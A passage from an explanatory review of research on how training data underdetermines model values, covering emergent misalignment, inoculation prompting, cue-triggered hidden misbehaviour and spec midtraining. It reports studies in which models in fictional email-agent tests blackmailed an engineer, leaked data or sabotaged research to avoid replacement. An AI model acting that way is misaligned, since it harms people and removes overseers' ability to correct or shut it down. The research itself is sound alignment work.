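Treatment 1 is better overall. Suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The 40 percent who would have had it anyway still give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. For the other 60 percent, nothing in the training data shows what either treatment does once their blood pressure is good. The system's internal model might predict that all of them recover with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0, or the reverse. Treatment 1's predicted lead can therefore be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points,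 so observers cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

In this simple case, the choice is predictable only if the known lead is larger than the share of patients with unknown outcomes. If 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure in training and the known lead were still 20 points, treatment 1 would lead by at least 10 points in any model that fits the data. Observations from several environments can also narrow the range. But if the system learns only that blood pressure will work differently in some unspecified way, observers can't rule out either treatment, however much behaviour they have seen.

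Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. Suppose the system pursues its own internal measure of health, which is good in at least 90 percent of cases where the intended measure is good. The guaranteed range for treatment 1's lead then runs from −64 to 82 points. If observers know nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −100 to 100, and they can infer nothing about the lead from the behaviour they have seen.

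Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They prove that behaviour alone can never show that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are even close to fair.

Like the impossibility theorem, these bounds allow for every internal model that fits the data. Inductive bias may make most of those models unlikely, so real systems could be more predictable than the bounds suggest.

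### Whether good values generalize as well as skill

A broader dispute is whether a system's good conduct will extend to new situations as reliably as its abilities do. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that it will not. People who share this view point out that failed plans correct the false beliefs behind them, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Their usual analogy is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People's intelligence kept working in an entirely new environment, but they also invented contraception, which lets them avoid passing on their genes.

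An agent needs an accurate model of the world to be fully capable, whatever its goal, so the code checker's beliefs about subtle bugs should be accurate. But that doesn't determine whether it reports the bugs.

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), a blog post, defends the opposite view. It argues that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models can often be small additions to a language model, which suggests that judging requires little beyond what the model already knows. People write about their values constantly, so pretraining provides plenty of material for learning them. The post also argues that uncertainty about whether an outcome is good is easier to handle than uncertainty about how to reach a goal, because a system can treat outcomes it is unsure about as bad.

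These are good reasons to expect that capable models will understand human values. They give less reason to expect that a model will report its beliefs honestly, because an evaluation simulator also needs an excellent understanding of what people value and accept. Judging is also easy only for people who can see the relevant facts, and the people watching the video of the vault cannot. The post acknowledges that a system trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors, and that it is still unclear how to make a system act on the values it understands.

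## Insecure code and the broad effects of narrow examples

Bad behavior can also spread far beyond the situations in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The examples covered only programming, so they did not determine how the model should behave on other subjects.

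### The same code, a different request

The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After fine-tuning a model on this dataset, the researchers asked it open questions, such as how to make money quickly. The model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or argued for enslaving humans.

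Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions. The 6 percent rate is probably the better guide to how often a new question of this kind would get a misaligned answer.

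Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets from the original experiment.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | Example answers | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

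The insecure and educational datasets train the model to produce the same code, so the difference in results must come from the requests. An assistant that simply does what users ask already fits the educational examples, so training on them puts little pressure on its character to change. The insecure examples don't fit that assistant, but they fit both one that harms users only when it writes code and one that harms users whenever it can. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request matters because it gives a non-malicious reason for the insecure code.

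Later tests found limits to this control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. With the same note, only 0.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers were. Nadaf did not find the original contrast in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and models trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. The first training step pushed towards misaligned answers only about 7 percent harder with the insecure dataset than with the educational one. Models evidently differ in how much they learn from the context of an example.

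Insecure code is one of several kinds of data with this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers to the same questions caused none. Mixing in correct answers reduced the misalignment, but it still appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, whereas code caused misalignment only once three quarters of the examples were insecure.

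### An instruction that accounts for the trait

If the educational examples did so little damage because of the request, developers should be able to get the same protection by adding an explanation to other data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They gave each training prompt an extra instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, fine-tuned as usual, and left the instruction out when they tested the model.

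In the simplest experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how the model then answered other questions when told only to be a helpful, concise assistant.

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 2% | 0% |
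| "You always respond in Spanish" | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps" | 0% | 96% |

With the neutral instruction, the model learned both habits. Each of the other instructions largely prevented the habit it named but not the other, even though no training example showed only one habit.

The instruction works by making every example fit a second policy, "answer in Spanish when told to", as well as "always answer in Spanish". The original model could already follow the second policy, so training has little to change. But every training example includes the instruction, so the data don't determine how the model should answer without it. Earlier training determines that instead, and in this case the model answers in English.

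Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the model is under less pressure to change when a trait is expected. In another experiment, they first taught the model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model "You are Bob" during later training then protected against Spanish about as well as naming the language did. Associating the name Alice with capital letters in the same way gave weaker protection. In a version where Alice spoke German, the name gave no protection if the researchers skipped the first stage, so the instruction's effect depended on what the model had already learned.

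They then applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. One was the insecure code, one contained answers that exploit flaws in a task's scoring, and one contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow habits. For insecure code, an instruction saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors failed, so the protection depended on what the instruction meant.

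In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. They trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. They reversed this correlation in the test data. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy it otherwise lost because of the correlation. Instructions about an unrelated feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

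Developers must therefore know roughly what they want to prevent. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. Across four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording can still matter a great deal. In a test on flattering users about their mathematics, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

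### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Since the training data do not determine what an inoculated model does without its instruction, they also do not determine what it does with a slightly different one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and then tested it with others. Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, but did not produce them in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Under the worst instruction tested, 31 percent of answers were misaligned.

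In a stranger case, the researchers mixed 90 examples that matched details of Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. When they used the answer format from those 90 examples, a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave that name without an instruction, but gave it nearly every time with the training instruction. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The models had apparently tied the behaviour to the words of the instruction as well as to its meaning.

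Two familiar remedies, mixing harmless examples into the data and training on harmless examples afterwards, have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the ordinary questions with a cue, such as a request to format the answer as Python text.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue from training |
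|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, educational dataset | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Harmless chats are distinguishing examples because a model that is malicious everywhere would answer them badly. They rule out that tendency, but not a tendency to be malicious whenever a prompt looks like programming. When the cue was present, the misconduct again extended well beyond bad code. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that clean contrasting data can enable a model to learn a hidden conditional behaviour.

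These are reasons to test inoculated models more widely, but not to abandon inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models. In that reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Both features also helped in their smaller experiments, which trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had learned from its own answers, 11.6 percent of its later answers under the original instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when it had learned from another model's. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1 percent after training on answers with written reasoning and 18.4 percent after training on answers produced without it.

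### A ready-made character

None of this explains why the model learns the broad solution rather than the narrow one. One proposal is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a competent assistant to write insecure code, so training on that code strengthens the character, along with its other habits.

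Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that the researchers had rewarded for wrong answers.

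Nadaf's experiment gives evidence that the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. The Qwen model read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful, so the differences in its internal activity reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing the shared part from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random part with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared part to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

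The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked any portrayal of a bad adviser rather than just the spread from one subject to others. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show that the structure came from pretraining.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on answers written in the voice of an evil character. These models became far more misaligned than models fine-tuned on merely incorrect advice, and their general knowledge stayed almost intact. This shows that character can spread from one subject to another. It is weaker evidence about insecure code, because those examples contain no stated malice and the model would have to infer the character.

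In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the characters back to ordinary writing, with mixed results. In four open models, they found features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. Strengthening one of these features in Google's Gemma 3 made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

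Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style could explain this difference. The form may matter more, because a villain's answer in the assistant's place suggests that the assistant is a villain, whereas a story about a villain gives little reason to think so. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) support this reading by showing that models became broadly misaligned after training on answers to chemistry questions that people had written on a public forum.

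Training on even the forum's most popular answers caused some misalignment, though less than training on the most unpopular ones. A villainous character does not easily explain this. Zhang and colleagues mention another possibility, that any further training can weaken earlier safety training. That cannot fully explain emergent misalignment either, because Wang and colleagues found just as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

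The character account is also incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account does not predict how coherent the new character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some of the bad answers would come from no particular character.

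### A general solution that is easier to learn

The other main proposal is that being harmful in general could be simpler to learn than misbehaving only in code, because the narrow behavior requires a model to learn both the misconduct and the limits on it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) measured both the general and narrow solutions and found the general one more efficient and more stable.

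Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution that training might have missed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule between runs. A run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but gave clearly better answers elsewhere would have been evidence of a narrower solution. They found no meaningful case of this, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested more questions. However, the failed search doesn't prove that no narrow solution exists, and all the runs used the same dataset and the same method of adjusting the weights.

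Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward, being a single number, carries much less information than a written example, so the broad tendency must be easy for training to produce. They take this as a sign that the model already represents that tendency.

On that reading the two proposals are compatible, since a character the model can already imitate would make the general solution easy to learn. Nadaf tried to distinguish them by spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects instead of one. If the model infers what kind of author it is imitating, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad author. The probability of misaligned answers rose by more than the separate effects explained, but a measure that also included the probability of good answers showed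 the opposite. Judged answers showed no reliable difference, so the test did not settle the question.

The insecure examples fit the narrow tendency as well as the broad one, so both proposals are claims about inductive bias and earlier training. The educational examples and the inoculation instructions change the outcome because they make the data also fit a third possibility, an assistant that is still trying to help.

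### Helpful examples and private information

Training data can damage a model's judgment without containing anything that looks harmful. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and gave each one two equally useful answers. In one version, the assistant looked through the user's emails and files whenever they seemed relevant, while in the other it asked for permission first. Neither version contained a privacy violation, because a personal assistant may reasonably use its employer's files.

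The researchers trained six models on each version and tested them on 493 situations in which an assistant had to decide whether to share personal details. Training on the first version lowered accuracy by an average of 70.2 percent relative to the original models, while training on the version that asked permission lowered it by less than 1.5 percent. A second test, of whether models bring up private information from earlier conversations at the wrong moment, showed a smaller average drop of about 15 percent.

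The examples fit at least two rules. One is to use private information freely on behalf of the person it belongs to, and the other is to use any available information that helps with the task. Only a case where sharing would be wrong distinguishes these rules, and the office data had none. The first version was less innocent than the comparison suggests, because it repeatedly rewarded looking at private files without asking, while the second version taught caution.

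Existing datasets give a fairer test than the office experiment because nobody designed them to loosen the models' handling of private information. Fine-tuning on a public collection of sympathetic conversations lowered accuracy by 24.3 percent in GPT-4o mini and 20.4 percent in GPT-4.1 mini. Customer support conversations lowered it by 17.1 and 18.9 percent. These drops were smaller than in the office experiment. School mathematics problems made almost no difference, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drops.

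Ordinary safety tests would have missed the problem. After training on the sympathetic or customer support conversations, the models' scores changed by at most 2 percent on a test of harmful requests and stayed the same or improved on a test of common sense. Inspecting the data beforehand may not be enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

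## Cheese preferences that taught two different values

When examples fit several rules, a developer can try to influence in advance which rule the model learns. Li and colleagues do this with a method called model spec midtraining, which uses a description of how the developer wants the model to behave. Some developers publish such a description, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. A language model first writes varied documents that discuss the description and the reasons behind it. The developer then trains the new model on these documents as ordinary text, after pretraining and before training on example conversations.

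### One taste, three possible values

In the simplest test, the conversations expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes could reflect a general preference for affordable things, a preference for things associated with American culture, or only opinions about cheese. A choice between a cheap foreign car and an expensive American one would distinguish the first two, but the conversations covered only cheese.

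Li and colleagues wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The affordability copy consistently preferred more affordable items in fields such as art, transport and fashion. The American-culture copy endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions about economics and culture. Control models trained on the documents and then on general instruction data, without the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

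The two copies learned from identical conversations and still came to favour different things elsewhere, so the conversations did not determine the value.

It is harder to show that the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese. Documents in favour of affordability might make a model prefer cheap things whatever it trains on next. Baines and colleagues approximately repeated the experiment on six models. They trained copies of each model with and without the documents, and with and without the cheese conversations, then calculated

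extra effect = (T_both − T_conversations) − (T_documents − T_neither),

where T is a model's score for the value and the subscript shows what it trained on. Suppose the documents raise the score by 0.2 in models that never see the cheese conversations and by 0.3 in models that do. The extra effect is then 0.1, which is the part that requires both.

| Model | Extra effect, affordability | Extra effect, America |
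|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

The 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero for the seven effects above 0.04, though barely for Gemma's 0.043. Llama, the model family in the original experiment, shows a clear extra effect for America and none for affordability. In OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, training on the documents alone made the model more pro-American than training on both the documents and the conversations. OLMo's extra effect is still positive because the conversations lowered the score even more in the copy that was not trained on the documents.

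Baines and colleagues did not have all the original data and scoring code, and they ran each condition only once, so their results don't refute the original ones. The results do suggest that documents don't reliably control how small models interpret later examples. Whether or not that is true, the cheese conversations don't determine which value a model learns.

### An email agent that may be replaced

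Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more realistic problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced. The model could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this test explained why fear of termination can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each example conversation that followed the documents had one question and one answer, with no emails or tools. The test used two Qwen models with 32 billion weights each, both already trained to follow instructions.

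The comparison method used conversations, without the documents, to train the model to write out its reasoning before answering. It was based on deliberative alignment, an existing method for training models to reason about safety rules. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, including Baines and colleagues' later measurements of the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, re-measured | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, re-measured |
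|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The new measurements confirm that the documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the conversations, and the further gain from the documents shrank from 7 percentage points to about 3.

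Training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also did better than the comparison method on both models. This could help developers who monitor a model's reasoning, because training directly on the reasoning may make it a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed. Models first trained on the documents did better at every conversation count. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach comparable results, and Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many with written reasoning and a sixtieth as many without it. These fractions don't account for the 41 million tokens of documents.

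With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions took almost no harmful actions. Part of its original problem therefore seems to have been too few examples rather than underdetermination. These conversations may also rule out more of the unintended motives, because they include the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. However, the two versions might still differ in harder situations, which this test can't show because both scored near zero, and these comparisons used only one training run per condition.

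### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about whether a spec should rely on clear rules or on explanations that help a model use its own judgment. A model that understands a rule's purpose might work out what to do in cases the rule does not mention. But values may be too vague to constrain a model, and a longer list of rules would cover more cases.

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added more detailed subrules to match the second's length. The Qwen models trained on equal amounts of documents and conversations for each spec.

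Both additions reduced harmful actions by the email agent. The difference between them was clearer in the models' written reasoning. The table shows how often the models reinterpreted a safety policy in that reasoning to justify doing harm.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule given without a reason could serve many purposes. For example, a model told to protect the company's work might decide that its own replacement threatens that work and that the rule permits sabotage. Stating the rule's purpose rules out that reading in every situation, while a subrule rules it out only in the cases it describes. The result supports adding reasons to rules, but it provides little evidence about replacing rules with reasons, because all three specs kept the five rules.

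### Reasons inside the examples

Developers can also put the reasons into the example answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios like the email agent's. Earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

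| Further training | Amount of text | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that discuss the ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Refusals that discuss the ethics | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the first set of refusals had little effect, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. In those examples, the assistant often carried on with its task and ignored the chance to misbehave. To get better answers, the researchers told the model writing them to think carefully about ethics, then removed this instruction before training. In the new examples, the assistant still refused but also explained why.

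A refusal without an explanation could come from an assistant that objects to blackmail, one that did not notice the opportunity, or one that thought blackmail would not work. An explanation rules out the last two, so examples with reasons can determine more about a model's values than examples that show only the right action. The new answers may also have been better in other ways, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the reasons.

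In the advice dataset, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this last revision, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, so discussing an ethical problem is not enough if the discussion is poor.

Training on the advice also had broader effects than training on scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on the advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in a wider automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

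### Stories about well-behaved machines

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came mainly from a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. When a scenario fell outside that training, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on its pretraining data, which included science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4's behavior supports this explanation, since it sabotaged research far more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

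If earlier training fills the gap, changing the earlier training should change the behaviour. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and about 12,000 stories in which an AI behaves well and a narrator describes its motives. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers do not know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of the stories to show psychological health, such as staying calm under criticism, but stories about any AI that is kind and ethical might have worked as well.

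In these experiments, the models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had not just memorised it. However, the models gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", so they had not fully taken on Claude's character.

The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that the effects of a different set of documents tended to disappear after training on reasoning tasks. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) has a similar aim: models should understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the revised Spec's principles, according to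 a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### Gemini learns to ask about 1 + 1

A team at Google DeepMind applied both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They began with a list of desirable traits and had a larger Gemini model write two kinds of training data. The first kind was documents, such as blog posts and emails, about a world in which Gemini has these traits. The second was single exchanges in which the assistant shows them while advising a user on a difficult situation.

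The tests were deliberately different from the training data. In one, Gemini played a therapist, and another model played a client who tried to get it to confirm delusions. In a second, an auditing model tried over five turns to provoke Gemini into violating a trait, changing its approach as it went. In the other two, Gemini acted as an agent, once under pressure to break constraints to perform well and once in the email scenario.

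Training on the example exchanges was the more dependable method here. It improved results on all four tests, though sometimes only slightly. Training on the documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the exchanges, without significantly reducing general ability. But the team spent many weeks on documents that brought no improvement and often severely damaged the model's abilities. Some early versions of the model could list the traits when asked about good principles but did not show them in conversation.

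One failure was a clear case of underdetermination. To teach Gemini to act on its own only when appropriate, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of an unclear request. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they fit both "always ask" and "ask when the request is unclear". An example of a clear question answered directly would have distinguished the two rules. The team found that mixing in ordinary training data helped a lot with problems of this kind.

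The researchers also suspected that they might have accidentally taught the model to accept delusions, because many example answers opened by validating the user's feelings. When they removed those examples and retrained the model, the share of answers with such openings fell from 26 to 20 percent, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. A model can therefore learn a surface feature of its examples without its values changing as developers expect.

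The team also tried preference data, pairing each answer that showed a trait with one written without any mention of the trait. A variant of DPO sometimes gave slightly better results than imitation, but it was harder to keep stable. They concluded it was not worth using.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose to study compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, so other safety training would interfere less. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another copy on questions with compassionate answers. Each dataset had roughly 2,500 items. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. The table shows how another language model scored the two copies' answers to 26 questions about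 animal welfare.

| Unrelated examples after the main training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row does not fairly compare documents with conversations, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from 0.19 million. The documents never mentioned people, but models trained on them also showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after further training. In a separate experiment, documents that presented compassion as a trait of AI assistants worked better than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. Describing the assistant's character may therefore affect its values more than making general claims about what is good.

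Most of the documents' advantage on animal welfare disappeared after 2,500 unrelated examples, and the last small difference in the table is not statistically significant. The gap narrowed partly because the other copy's score rose, although it learned nothing more about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of the new examples caused this rise. If so, the score partly measures skill at answering questions.

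The unrelated examples contained no evidence against compassion. In the shop's simple reward model, training never changed what the data did not determine. But in a language model, the same weights contribute to many kinds of answers, so training on one subject can alter a value that the new examples never test. The order of training may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on the documents in this comparison after it had learned to follow instructions, whereas an earlier study that started with models not yet trained to do so found that the effects of its documents lasted.

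## Ship dispatchers and the effect of a little conflicting data

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents lost much of their effect once the model was trained on later examples that had nothing to do with animals. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few of the later examples contradict the documents. They invented a world of sea trade in which AI dispatchers decide which ship's crew gets each trading run. Because the world is fictional, a model has few associations with it from pretraining.

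A dispatcher there can act on either of two motives. One is profit, which favors the cheapest crew because each run pays a fixed price. The other is to follow a charter whose rules have nothing to do with cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies only if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank.

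### Examples that fit both motives

In one training example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. The table adds up each crew's fees.

| Crew | Skill | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the cheapest crew and the only one with enough skill, so both motives lead to the same choice. If Kest charged 200 more, Uvara would be the cheapest, and the case would become a distinguishing example. The example answer is a single line that assigns the run to Kest without giving a reason.

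Training had three stages:

1. In midtraining, one copy of a pretrained model read invented memos, blog posts and reports about dispatchers who follow the charter. Another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both also read an equal amount of ordinary text, and a control copy read only ordinary text.
2. All the copies then trained on about 100 million tokens of general instruction data.
3. Finally, they trained on 8,192 dispatching examples.

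The researchers used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion. The amount of training text about dispatchers ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. They then tested each copy on 3,000 decisions in which the charter and profit called for different crews.

### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

When all 8,192 examples were ambiguous, the GLM copy that had read about the charter followed it in 90 percent of the test decisions. The copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92 percent of them. As with the cheese conversations, the same examples led to different values depending on what the model had read before.

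The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. The second chose the cheapest crew only 46 percent of the time and followed the charter 38 percent of the time. It therefore still chose by profit slightly more often than by the charter, though Baines and colleagues describe both changes as reversals.

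The table shows how often each copy followed the charter. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma was trained on 50 million tokens about dispatchers, and the other two models were trained on 190 million.

| Model | Documents about | Ambiguous examples only | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion weights | Neither | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| | The charter | 65% | 9% | 88% |
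| | Profit | 12% | 3% | 67% |
| Gemma, 27 billion weights | Neither | 43% | 10% | 85% |
| | The charter | 75% | 5% | 91% |
| | Profit | 12% | 3% | 78% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Neither | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| | The charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| | Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

With 164 examples favouring profit, the charter documents made almost no difference to either Gemma model. Training GLM on more charter documents barely helped, and it followed the charter 17 percent of the time after a billion tokens about it. The profit documents had a more persistent effect on GLM than on the other models. After the same 164 examples, the copy of GLM trained on those documents followed the charter only half as often as the control.

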